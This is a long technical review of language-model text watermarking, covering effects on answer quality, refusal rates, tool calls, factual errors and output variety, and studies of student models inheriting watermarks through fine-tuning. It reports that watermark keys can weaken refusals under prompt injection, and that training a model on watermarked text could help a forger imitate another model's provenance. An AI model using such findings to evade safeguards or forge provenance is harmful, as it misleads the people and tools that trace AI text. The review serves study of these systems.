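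A rerun supports this reading. Sander and colleagues repeated five of the benchmarks with five different keys and compared the results with five unwatermarked runs that used different seeds. The average HumanEval score was 97.6 per cent with the watermark and 97.1 without, but scores varied more across keys (a standard deviation of 2.4 points) than across seeds (0.9). When the software skipped the watermark wherever a window had already occurred in the same answer, the average was 97.8 and the standard deviation fell to 0.7. Five keys give only a rough estimate of the spread, but it is large enough that a three-point drop under one key, like Llama's, isn't surprising.

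Meta also asked people to compare 6,000 pairs of answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Two thousand pairs were in English and a thousand each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which answer had the watermark. A majority preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the unwatermarked one in 620. The other 4,737 pairs counted as ties. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +1.4 percentage points, well inside the researchers' margin of five points. Only the Arabic interval exceeded that margin, reaching 5.2 points.

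The model had instructions to write 50 to 150 words of plain prose, so these results rule out a large effect only on short explanations. They also cover only the finished answers. Before answering, the model wrote out its reasoning, which averaged 240 tokens with the watermark and 207 without. Sander and colleagues think sampling variance probably explains the 16 per cent difference. That seems doubtful, because the reasoning was longer in all five languages and the key never changed. Repeating the test with other keys would show whether the watermark lengthens reasoning in general or only with this key.

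### Refusals, tool calls and factual errors

Developers train models to be truthful and helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which is called alignment. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether watermarks interfere with alignment. They used green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks at a temperature of 1.0, first on four models with up to 8 billion parameters and then on larger ones. Their tests included 3,819 harmful prompts and 680 harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

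The watermarks affected the models differently. Phi-3-Mini became more cautious, and its refusals of harmless questions rose by 14.2 per cent with the green list and 43.5 per cent with Gumbel-max. Qwen2-7B became less cautious. Its refusals of harmless questions fell by 7.0 per cent with the green list and 9.1 per cent with Gumbel-max, and its unsafe answers rose by 1.2 and 3.9 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B refused about as many harmless questions as before but gave more unsafe answers.

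Some of these changes may be due to chance. Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 of the 680 harmless questions without a watermark. If the percentages are relative to that number, the green list added about 14 refusals and Gumbel-max about 44. The difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of at most 13 refusals, so 14 more could easily be chance, while 44 more could not. A seed control like the one Nemecek and colleagues used would have shown whether the smaller changes were chance.

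The evidence against the green list is stronger. Verma and colleagues gradually raised its boost and scored the answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. The scores fell as the boost grew, while those of the unwatermarked model stayed stable. Truthfulness also fell in all four smaller models, more with the green list than with Gumbel-max. Among the larger models, Mistral-Small-24B became much less truthful, but Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B stayed close to their original truthfulness scores.

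As a remedy, the paper also proposes generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the one the reward model prefers. This largely restored the original behaviour and hardly affected detection. But it needed a modified version of Gumbel-max, because the original version produces the same answer each time. The modified version is no longer distortion-free, and lowers a word's average probability from 0.90 to about 0.82.

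*The Provenance Tax*, published by the security company Lasso in September 2026, tested SynthID-Text, the method that Google and Anthropic have adopted. It covered six models, again in the distortion-free setting. The watermark changed whether models refused harmful requests, and it weakened refusals under prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the model reads. In AI agents, which act through software tools, it changed whether the model called the right tool with the right details. On some models, these changes were larger than those caused by changing the temperature. The effects depended on the model and the key, and overall scores could hide them because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

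Lasso Security therefore also counted how often the watermarked and unwatermarked runs disagreed on the same prompt. This shows how predictable a safeguard is, but runs can disagree even without a watermark. If a model refuses a prompt 90 per cent of the time, two ordinary runs will disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Temperature is also an imperfect basis for comparison, because a small change in it can leave most words the same if the random numbers don't change. The company sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the problem, though its finding that the key matters agrees with Meta's rerun.

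In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (October 2026), Ye, Hu and colleagues tested whether watermarks cause factual errors. They gave models a passage containing the answer to a question, then compared accuracy with and without a watermark. They subtracted the number of wrong answers the watermark corrected from the number of right answers it spoiled, so random changes in both directions should cancel. Accuracy fell under all six methods tested, including SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max, and generally fell further when the watermark was easier to detect. With the green list, accuracy fell most for numbers and dates.

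Ye and colleagues propose two causes of the added errors. The watermark can directly make a wrong date or name more likely, and earlier watermarked words can draw the model's attention away from the passage. To separate the two, they switched the watermark off at the factual words. Attention to the relevant part of the passage still declined as the watermark in the preceding text became stronger. When they left factual words unmarked and also artificially raised attention to the passage, about 90 per cent of the added errors disappeared, at a setting where the detector caught 90 per cent of watermarked texts.

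The second cause is hard to reconcile with the theory of distortion-free methods. Averaged over keys, Gumbel-max gives each possible sequence of earlier words the same probability as ordinary sampling does, so those words can't lower accuracy on average unless windows recur within the answer. Accuracy can still fall under a particular key. Ye and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the pairs of answers, which doesn't measure how much results vary between keys.

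### How one key can shift many answers at once

Much of the apparent conflict between the quality tests and the alignment tests comes from comparing results for different watermarking schemes. A green list weakens strong preferences even on average over keys, as it did with "overcast". A word of refusal with a 90 per cent chance and a single rival would drop to 85 per cent on average with a boost of 2 and a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, the settings for Verma and colleagues' published examples. The reassuring results from Google, Nemecek and colleagues, and Meta all concern distortion-free methods, so they don't contradict the finding that green lists harm alignment.

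The results for Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text seem to conflict, and shared windows are a likely explanation. Chat software inserts the same few tokens before every answer. If the watermark window reaches back to them, the first word of every answer gets the same pseudo-random values whatever the user asked, and that word often determines whether the model refuses.

Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of beginning its reply to each of 100 harmless questions with "Sorry", and otherwise begins with "Sure". Without a watermark, it would refuse about 40 of them. Under Gumbel-max with a shared first window, it would refuse all 100 under 40 per cent of keys and none under the rest. The average over keys is still 40, as the theory predicts. Real shifts would be smaller because real questions differ in how likely a refusal is, but they could still make one model more cautious and another more compliant,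 as Verma and colleagues observed.

On this explanation, a distortion-free watermark doesn't make models less safe in general, but a particular key can make a particular model less safe. That is a problem for a company that uses one key for all its customers, because the effect lasts until the key changes. Researchers could easily check the explanation by repeating the refusal tests with twenty or thirty keys. If it is correct, the shifts should average nearly zero for Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text, but not for a green list. A company could also run its safety tests with the key it plans to use, and choose another if the results are poor.

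### Identical answers to the same prompt

Plain Gumbel-max with one key always gives the same answer to a prompt, so a user who asked for another version would get the same text. The method can also make a model loop, because a repeated window of text tends to produce the same next word. When Meta had a model write 5,000 mathematical solutions for a distillation test, 48.0 per cent passed the quality filter without a watermark but only 39.8 per cent with Gumbel-max, largely because of such loops.

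TextSeal restores some variety with its second key. At each token, the software uses the main key with a probability of 0.9 and the second with a probability of 0.1, so two answers to the same prompt use different keys at 18 per cent of tokens. When two words are equally likely, different keys select different words half the time. The answers therefore diverge at 9 per cent of such choices, or after about 11 of them on average. The answers would diverge after about four if the software used both keys equally, and after two without a watermark. Once they diverge, their windows differ, and so do the random values that follow.

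The second key makes detection harder, because the detector can't know which key selected a token and has to average the scores from both. With equal use, averaging halves the watermark's contribution to the score but reduces the random noise only by a factor of √2. The detector then needs about twice as many tokens to be equally confident. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, avoid this loss by merging the two keys' values into one and blending it with fresh noise:

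blended value = ρ × G + √(1 − ρ²) × η

Here G is the merged value for a candidate token, and η is noise that the software redraws each time. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The software converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1 and applies the Gumbel-max rule. When ρ is 1, the key fully determines this number, and when ρ is 0, there is no watermark.

The entropy budget in OpenAI's textGrain also preserves variety. In the illustrative 70:30 case, two answers would diverge after between two and three fifty-fifty choices, almost as soon as without a watermark. *TextSeal2* compares several methods at equal variety, using 200-token answers and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The original TextSeal detected 81 per cent of the answers, SynthID-Text and textGrain each detected 89 per cent, and TextSeal2 detected 91 per cent. The differences among the top three are within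 the margin of error.

No design can avoid the trade-off altogether. The same paper proves that a distortion-free watermark can't gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes there. The practical effect depends on how varied the model's output was before watermarking. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers during training, already makes the answers of many reasoning models repetitive, so the extra loss may be small for them. The loss matters more for brainstorming, or for software that generates many candidates and selects the best.

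### What outsiders cannot test

Users cannot switch off the watermark in Gemini or Claude, so nobody outside Google and Anthropic can run Nemecek and colleagues' three-way comparison on those products. Someone who saved many answers from an older Claude model before the rollout could compare them with new ones, but other changes to the service might affect the result. Outsiders also don't know how strong the deployed watermarks are, whether the software turns them off where entropy is low, or how many keys each company uses. They can check for hidden characters and extra tokens, and the results so far are consistent with Anthropic's statement that its watermark adds neither.

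Statistical probing has had limited success. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* describes tests that look for a watermark by sending a model thousands of similar prompts. The researchers found no reliable evidence of one in the Gemini 1.5 API, which was consistent with Google's statement that only the app and website used the watermark. The app and website weren't suitable for so many queries, so the researchers ran SynthID-Text on their own model, where their test for green-list-like patterns clearly detected it.

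OpenAI's API offers a better opportunity because customers can turn textGrain on for selected models. They can collect answers with the watermark, answers without it, and a second unwatermarked set as a control. That would be enough to measure code correctness and refusal rates on a commercial model under the same key its users get.

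## The Llama experiment: fine-tuning on watermarked answers

Models that train on watermarked text can pick up some of its statistical biases. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed this by fine-tuning one Llama model on watermarked answers from another. In the later TextSeal paper, Sander and colleagues also found traces of distortion-free watermarks in student models. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports a trace in students that learned only from a watermarked evaluator's scores.

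The word "radioactive" comes from image research in 2020, when Sablayrolles and colleagues altered pictures so that any classifier trained on them would carry a detectable trace. A text dataset is radioactive at a level α, say one in 100,000, if a statistical test can reject, with a p-value below α, the hypothesis that a model was not trained on it. The same dataset may therefore be radioactive under a sensitive test but not under a less sensitive one.

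### The teacher, the student and the six mixtures

The teacher was Llama-2-chat-7B, a chat model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave it an instruction and three examples, then asked it to write twenty more pairs of instructions and answers. They repeated this until they had 100,000 usable pairs with a watermark (about 14 million tokens) and another 100,000 without one.

The experiment used a strong green-list watermark, with a boost of 3.0, a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list and a window of two tokens. If "overcast" and "grey" start out equally likely and only "overcast" is green, the model picks "overcast" over "grey" 95 per cent of the time. About 100 tokens of the teacher's text were enough to detect the watermark with a p-value of one in a million, which implies that nearly half of the tokens were green, compared with a quarter in unmarked text.

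The student was Llama-1-7B, an older model that Meta had trained on different data. The researchers fine-tuned a copy on each of six mixtures, in which 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the data had the watermark. Each mixture had about 14 million tokens, and each student went through its mixture three times. The unwatermarked data came from the same teacher as the watermarked data, so every student was fine-tuned only on synthetic text. Differences between the students therefore can't come from the general effects of training on machine-written text.

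### Why ordinary detection mostly fails

Running the usual watermark detector on text the student writes is a poor way to look for a trace, because the green lists for different windows are unrelated. A student might learn from its training data that "overcast" is especially common after "cold and", but that wouldn't help it predict which words the key favours after "wet and".

The student can therefore produce extra green tokens only after windows that occurred in its watermarked training data. After any other window, it chooses green tokens about a quarter of the time, as would a model trained without watermarked text. Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token windows, and 14 million tokens of text can contain at most 1.4 per cent of them. Common windows recur often, so the training data covers a larger share of the windows in ordinary writing, but much of the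 student's text still carries no watermark signal.

Scoring more text helps reveal a weak signal, but it also magnifies small biases in the test, so a detector that is reliable on a few hundred tokens can raise false alarms on a million.

### The radioactivity test

The test needs the secret key, so the tester would normally work for the company that owns the teacher. How well the test works depends on the tester's access to the student and to the answers it was trained on. The tester may be able to run the student and see its predictions, as with an open-weight model, or may see only the text it writes. The tester may also have saved the answers the student's developer trained on, for example because the developer used an identifiable account. Sander and colleagues consider it most realistic that the tester doesn't know which answers the developer used.

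With access to the student itself, the test has five steps:

1. The tester collects watermarked text from the teacher. This can be the saved training answers or, if the tester doesn't have them, new answers on similar subjects.
2. The tester feeds this text through the student. At each position, the student sees the real text so far, and the software records which token it considers most likely to come next.
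3. As in ordinary detection, the tester checks whether each predicted token is on the green list for its window.
4. The tester discards predictions that could be green merely because of repetition.
5. The tester counts the remaining green predictions and calculates how likely such a count would be if each had a 25 per cent chance of being green.

The second step makes the test sensitive. The watermarked text repeatedly gives the student the kind of windows where a trace could exist, whereas text the student generated itself could drift into windows it never learned.

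If the tester can see only the student's text, the next best option is to ask the student the teacher's questions and score its answers. Sander and colleagues scored only tokens that followed windows common in the teacher's watermarked text. In one test with 1 per cent watermarked data, this filter lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 tokens. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a later test for this situation that narrows the search further, to places where the next word is uncertain. Fine-tuning changes a model most in those places, so the trace is concentrated there.

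### Repetition and other false alarms

The fourth step guards against copying. Suppose "nice" is green after "weather is", and a watermarked passage contains "The weather is nice" twice. When a model reaches the second "The weather is", it will probably predict "nice" because it has just read that sentence. This would count as a green prediction even if the model had never trained on watermarked text.

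The tester therefore scores a window only the first time it appears in a passage, and counts each combination of window and predicted token only once in the whole test. When the student answers questions, the tester also ignores windows that appeared in the question.

Sander and colleagues checked these rules on the student that had trained on no watermarked data, for which p-values should average 0.5. With all the rules, the average was 0.46 using the student's predictions and 0.42 using only its text. When the researchers removed repeated combinations but did not guard against copying, the averages fell to 0.053 and below 10⁻³⁰. The second average would have looked like overwhelming evidence that the student had trained on watermarked data.

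A secret key can also favour common phrases by chance. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, give the example of a key that raises the green share of unmarked text from 50 to 50.5 per cent. Over 225,000 tokens, that half-point would produce a p-value of about one in a million. They recommend testing many keys on unmarked text and choosing one without this bias. In the Llama experiment, the student trained without watermarked data served as a direct check on this problem, and it showed no trace of the watermark.

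The test doesn't work for every kind of watermark. WaterMax generates several versions of a passage without favouring any token, then keeps the version with the most green tokens. Fernandez and colleagues ran the radioactivity test on WaterMax text with a model that had never trained on it, and got a p-value of one in a million. The selected passages are ones where natural word choices happen to be green, so any model that makes similar choices will test positive, even if it never trained on them.

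### How much watermarked data leaves a trace

At 5 per cent watermarked data, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵ for a tester who could run the student but didn't have its training answers. The results for the other kinds of access differed widely:

| What the tester has | Result |
|---|---|
| The student's predictions and the training answers | Below 10⁻³⁰ at 1% watermarked data |
| The student's predictions, but not the training answers | Below 10⁻⁵ at 5%, below 10⁻¹⁰ at 10% |
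| Only the student's text, plus the training answers | Below 10⁻¹⁰ at 1% |
| Only the student's text, without the training answers | About 10⁻⁵ at 10% |

The tests with access to the student's predictions scored 225,000 tokens, while those that used only its text scored up to 600,000, so the advantage of using predictions is even larger per token. When 10 per cent of the training data was watermarked and the training answers were unknown, the average p-value at 250,000 tokens was about 10⁻¹² from predictions and 10⁻³ from text.

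Partial knowledge of the training data also helps detection. With 5 per cent of the training data watermarked, Sander and colleagues tested a mix of training answers and other watermarked answers that the student had never seen. The p-value was about 10⁻⁵·⁸ when only one in 1,000 of the test answers came from the training data, and 10⁻¹⁶ when one in 20 did.

A tester can also detect without a watermark that a developer trained on another model's text, because models usually predict passages they have trained on better than new ones. But the tester needs the actual training answers, and in the researchers' comparison the method became unreliable when those answers made up less than about 2 per cent of the tester's saved collection. With a watermark, the tester can use new text from the same teacher model, because the watermark creates patterns that recur across many texts.

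These p-values come from one student per mixture. The researchers ran the test on ten different batches of text in most settings, but they didn't repeat the fine-tuning. The results are convincing evidence that those students carried a trace, but we can't tell from them how much its strength would vary if someone trained the same student again. Sander and colleagues also acknowledge that 5 per cent is not a universal threshold.

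### What makes the trace stronger or weaker

The researchers compared training methods using fully watermarked data and scored 10,000 predictions from each student on new watermarked text. The last column in the table below converts each p-value into the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeded chance. This measures the trace's size better because p-values shrink very quickly as a signal grows.

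| Training | p-value | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Main set-up, 7 billion parameters | 10⁻³²·⁴ | 11.9 |
| 13 billion parameters | 10⁻³³·² | 12.1 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 10⁻⁵⁸·⁰ | 16.1 |
| One pass through the data | 10⁻²⁰·⁸ | 9.5 |
| Four passes | 10⁻³⁴·⁸ | 12.4 |
| Q-LoRA | 10⁻¹¹·⁰ | 6.7 |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Raising it tenfold made the trace about a third larger. Most of the trace formed during the first pass through the data, and the fourth pass added little. Using Q-LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources and trains only a small set of added parameters, roughly halved the trace. In general, the more closely a student fits its training data, the more of the watermark it learns.

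The student model's size hardly mattered, though only two students of similar size were compared. Replacing the teacher with a 13- or 65-billion-parameter version also made almost no difference. Today's largest models are far bigger, and this experiment can't show whether they learn tilts more easily.

Window length had the largest effect. For this test, the researchers had the teacher model continue Wikipedia articles, trained student models only on the watermarked continuations, and scored 30,000 tokens of text the students generated.

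| Window | Green list | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 10⁻⁴³·⁷ | 10⁻⁴⁷·² |
| Two tokens | 10⁻¹⁰·² | 10⁻¹⁸·⁴ |
| Four tokens | 10⁻¹·⁴ | 10⁻²·⁸ |

A short window recurs more often, so the student trains on the same tilt many times, and that window is more likely to appear again in the test. With four tokens, each window is rarer, and the average result for the green list was only about one in 25. The watermark was about equally detectable in the original training texts at all three lengths, so a weaker watermark doesn't explain the weaker trace.

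Google's published experiments with SynthID-Text, a commercial watermark, used a window of four. A trace from such a watermark would be much harder to find than the headline results for Llama suggest, at least with a dataset of this size. But it might still be there. The green list's p-value of 10⁻¹·⁴ corresponds to a score about 1.8 standard deviations above chance, and scoring twenty times as many tokens would raise that to about eight if the share of green tokens stayed the same.

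The strength of the watermark evidence also depends on the rest of the training data. With 10 per cent watermarked data, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁵ when the rest came from the same teacher without a watermark, but 10⁻³² when people had written the rest. Sander and colleagues suspect this is because human answers share fewer word sequences with the watermarked ones. That is plausible, since unwatermarked text from the same teacher would contain many of the same windows without the tilt, which would partly weaken the tilt the student learns.

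Further training on clean data weakens the trace but doesn't necessarily remove it. The researchers took a student trained on 10 per cent watermarked data and fine-tuned it again on conversations written by people, with the same settings. Its p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. If both tests scored the same number of tokens, the trace shrank by only about 30 per cent, from 7.9 standard deviations to 5.6. The second round was no longer than the first, so the result doesn't show whether a trace would survive much heavier training.

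### What the benchmark scores show about harm

Sander and colleagues also tested whether the watermark made the students less capable. They used factual questions (Natural Questions and TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), programming problems (HumanEval) and multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU). The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Watermarked data | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
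|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.2 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 28.4 |
| 0% | 5.0 | 33.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 33.6 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 35.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 35.0 |
| 100% | 5.6 | 36.4 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 31.0 |

The researchers conclude that the watermark had no significant effect. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes a version of the study, adds that the scores don't rise or fall with the share of watermarked data. That is broadly right, but two of the results for fully watermarked data need closer examination.

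On HumanEval, the score fell from 12.8 to 9.8 per cent, or from 21 solved problems to 16. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a HumanEval score for a model of this kind has a margin of error of about four points. The three-point drop is within that margin.

The MMLU result is harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning raised the score by 5.2 points without the watermark and by only 2.6 with fully watermarked data. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But the students trained on 5 and 50 per cent watermarked data did slightly better than the one trained on none, which would be odd if the watermark did damage. TriviaQA also moved by a similar amount in the opposite direction, from 33.6 to 36.4, which would have to count as evidence of a benefit if the MMLU drop counts as evidence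 of harm.

Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation for both. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned models on the same data with different random seeds and found that scores varied between runs by roughly twice the ordinary sampling error. If the same were true here, two equivalent students would often differ by about a point on MMLU or TriviaQA. Gaps of 2.6 and 2.8 points would then be unusual, but not astonishing among fifteen comparisons with the unwatermarked student.

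Besides the watermark, the datasets also differed in their questions and subjects, because the teacher wrote the instructions as well as the answers. A second unwatermarked dataset, generated with a new random seed, would have shown how much this matters.

The table is therefore good evidence against a large loss of ability, especially since the watermark was so strong, but it can't rule out a loss of two or three points. The students were also weak models by current standards. They failed nearly nine in ten of the mathematics problems even without a watermark, which makes subtle damage hard to detect on that benchmark. The researchers didn't test refusals or variety, which watermarks can affect in the model that carries them.

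### A detectable trace and a harmful change

A p-value measures how confident a tester can be that a trace exists, not how much the trace changes the student. At 5 per cent watermarked data, the p-value of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to about 25.4 per cent green predictions instead of 25, or four extra in every 1,000, on text chosen to bring them out. With fully watermarked data, about 30 per cent of predictions were green.

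The confidence comes from the number of tokens. If the green share stayed at 25.4 per cent, the same student would give very different p-values in tests of different lengths:

| Predictions scored | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 225,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁹ |

The student is the same in all these rows. A 150-token answer from it would contain, on average, less than one extra green token, usually one that was already a reasonable choice. Sander and colleagues print several of their students' answers, including definitions of "sustainability" from the students trained on 0, 10 and 100 per cent watermarked data. The three definitions are identical.

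Even if the average is small, a few changes could still be important. Replacing a correct dose with an incorrect one does harm that replacing "overcast" with "grey" doesn't. Measuring harm requires checking directly whether the student makes more errors, refuses different requests or gives less varied answers.

The radioactivity test can also miss real damage. It counts only changes that match the watermark key, and wrong answers in the training data may not match it. Suppose a watermark led a teacher model to get a date wrong in 50 of its 100,000 answers. A student model could learn those errors and repeat them to users, while the count of green predictions would barely change.

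## Student models that learn a teacher's watermark

The Llama students learned the watermark only slightly, producing about four extra green tokens in every 1,000 predictions when 5 per cent of their training data was watermarked. A student that learned much more of the pattern would write watermarked text without the key or any special software, and the teacher's detector would flag its answers.

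In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to train student models to reproduce a teacher's watermark. This training could bring watermarks to open-weight models, whose users choose their own sampling software. It could also help a forger write text that seems to come from someone else's model.

### How a tilt becomes a habit

A student can learn a watermark because the key stays the same. Under Gumbel-max, for example, the teacher may write "overcast" whenever "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely after "today was cold and". Training raises the probability of the word that followed, so the student becomes more likely to write "overcast" after those words, much as it learns that "Mathematica" follows "Principia". Training doesn't distinguish between patterns that come from the key and those that come from the language.

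Distortion-free methods don't prevent this, because a student trained on one company's answers may see only one key.

Gu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as both teacher and student, and taught the watermark in two ways:

- **Matching probabilities.** The student reads ordinary web text. At each position, the software calculates the teacher's next-token distribution with the watermark applied, and training moves the student's distribution towards it. The quantity to minimise is the sum of q × log(q / s) over all tokens, where q is the teacher's watermarked probability and s is the student's. The student learns from the whole tilt at every position, but the trainer needs the teacher's probabilities, and both models must share a vocabulary.
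- **Training on sampled text.** The teacher writes 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens, about 164 million tokens in all, and the student trains on them once. Anyone who can collect a chatbot's answers can use this method.

The researchers tested three kinds of watermark: green lists, Gumbel-max and a scheme that Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed in 2023. Each student wrote 5,000 passages of 200 tokens with ordinary sampling. The table gives the median p-value for Gumbel-max and for green lists that cover a quarter of the vocabulary and have a boost of 2.

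| Watermark | Window | Teacher | Student, matched probabilities | Student, sampled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | None | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list | 1 token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list | 2 tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 tokens | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max | 3 tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

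The students learned to write watermarked text when the watermark used a short window. Even at the strict threshold of 3 in 100,000, a detector would flag a typical passage from the student that learned a green list with a one-token window. The student doesn't have to be a copy of the teacher. Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model with a different vocabulary, learned the same watermarks from Llama's text about as well.

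With a two-token window, the students learned the Gumbel-max watermark far better than the green-list watermark, even though only Gumbel-max is distortion-free. This is probably because Gumbel-max shifts token probabilities more under a fixed key.

### Why some watermarks need more examples

Gu and colleagues say that "lower-distortion" watermarks are harder to learn. They use the term loosely to mean watermarks that change the text less, and it covers two separate difficulties in learning a watermark.

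One is window length. In 164 million tokens of text, each possible one-token window occurs about 5,000 times on average, but each possible two-token window occurs only 0.16 times, so most of the longer windows appear rarely or never in the student's training data.

The other is the size of the tilt. Suppose a student must learn from sampled text that the key favours "overcast" in a fifty-fifty choice. With a boost of 2, the student needs about seven examples of the window for the tilt to be twice as large as the random variation in the sample. With a boost of 1, which raises the probability only to 0.73, it needs about 19. In general, halving the tilt quadruples the number of examples needed.

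More data helps with both. The p-values kept falling as the researchers increased the training text from 5 million to 164 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Training a student to match probabilities for five times as long lowered its median p-value for the green list with a two-token window from 0.1 to 0.012. The signal is still too weak to flag a single passage, but the drop suggests that a long window delays learning rather than preventing it.

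Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme takes its random values from a secret list, here with 256 entries, instead of using a watermark window. It moves one entry along the list with each token, and can start at a different entry each time to avoid repeating the same answer. With 256 possible starting points, students trained on sampled text still reached the lowest p-value the test could give, 0.0001, while a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities reached only 0.08. Gu and colleagues suspect that the sampled passages contained an extra clue, because each one follows the list from a single starting point.

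A student model can also fail to learn a distortion-free watermark. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, simulated 30 participants who each trained a copy of a small model on their own data, while a server averaged the changes. Two participants used watermarked text. With a strong green list, testing the averaged 410-million-parameter model for the watermark gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴ after training on instructions and answers. A version of Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme left no trace, even when nine participants used it. On web text, the green-list trace was stronger in larger models, with the p-value falling from 0.17 at 70 million parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ at 410 million. These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue.

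### Two keys in one training set

A student model that trains on watermarked text from several companies learns from several keys at once. Gu and colleagues tested a simple version of this case with a single teacher, marking half of the sampled passages with one key and half with another.

The student learned both patterns, but each was much weaker than with a single key. For the green list with a one-token window, the median p-value rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ with one key to 0.01 and 0.03 with two. Measured in standard deviations, each trace kept about 40 to 50 per cent of its strength, which is close to what simple averaging predicts, since half of the examples of any window follow an unrelated list. The Gumbel-max traces kept about a third of their strength.

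On the web, each company's text makes up far less than half of the total, and most text has no watermark. A model trained on this mixture is unlikely to write text that any one company's detector would flag, although a more sensitive test might still find traces of several keys.

### What ordinary training does to the habit

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned some of their watermarked students again on unwatermarked web text, and the watermark disappeared from the students' writing. This happened because ordinary text contains many of the same windows without the tilt. A student that still predicts "overcast" too often does worse on that text, and training corrects it.

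Newer results show that the pattern can disappear from a student's text while a trace remains in its parameters. In *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) took students that had learned mathematics from a watermarked teacher and trained them further on clean examples of code and science. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, their new test of the students' text detected more than 90 per cent of the students before this training and 1 per cent afterwards. But the researchers could still detect 95 per cent even after the further training by feeding the original training answers through the students and examining the students' predictions, as in the Llama experiment.

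The subject of the later training probably matters too. Gu and colleagues used the same kind of web text from which their students had learned the watermark, so the same windows kept recurring. If a student had learned the watermark from mathematical solutions, later training on code and science would repeat fewer of those windows.

### Meta's test with reasoning traces

Gu and colleagues wanted their student models to learn the watermark, but a developer who copies a model wants only its abilities and usually has far less text to train on. In May 2026, Sander and colleagues tested this second case in the TextSeal paper, using three distortion-free watermarks with three-token windows.

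The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the student was Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers chose 5,000 mathematics problems that the student couldn't solve. They had the teacher attempt the set once each with Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text, and once without a watermark. They kept a solution, or trace, only if it was complete, reached the right answer and didn't repeat itself. Between 1,991 and 2,408 traces per version passed. The Gumbel-max traces averaged about 2,400 tokens and the others 3,300 to 3,500. Each student trained on its traces for three passes.

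All three watermarks left a trace. The radioactivity test scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million of each student's predictions. The p-value was about 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel-max, 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal and 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal, and doesn't explain the difference. Either figure is far beyond any reasonable threshold.)

The trace was still very small. The p-value implies that the Gumbel-max student's predictions had an average detection score below 1.01, compared with 1 for unmarked text.

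To see whether the watermark harmed the students, the researchers tested them on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school math problems. The four sets of traces differed in size, so the researchers repeated the training twice, once with 1,991 traces per student and once with about 15.1 million characters per student. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and the student scored 64.5 before training.

| Watermark in the training traces | All traces | Equal number of traces | Equal amount of text |
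|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| Gumbel-max | 78.8 | 77.7 | 78.6 |
| TextSeal | 79.9 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| SynthID-Text | 75.2 | 78.8 | 79.6 |

The watermarked student scored higher than the unwatermarked one in six of nine comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two, by 0.3 and 1.1 points. These results show no sign of harm, but the test could easily miss a moderate effect. With 1,319 problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a true loss would have to be roughly 4.5 points for a single comparison to detect it four times out of five.

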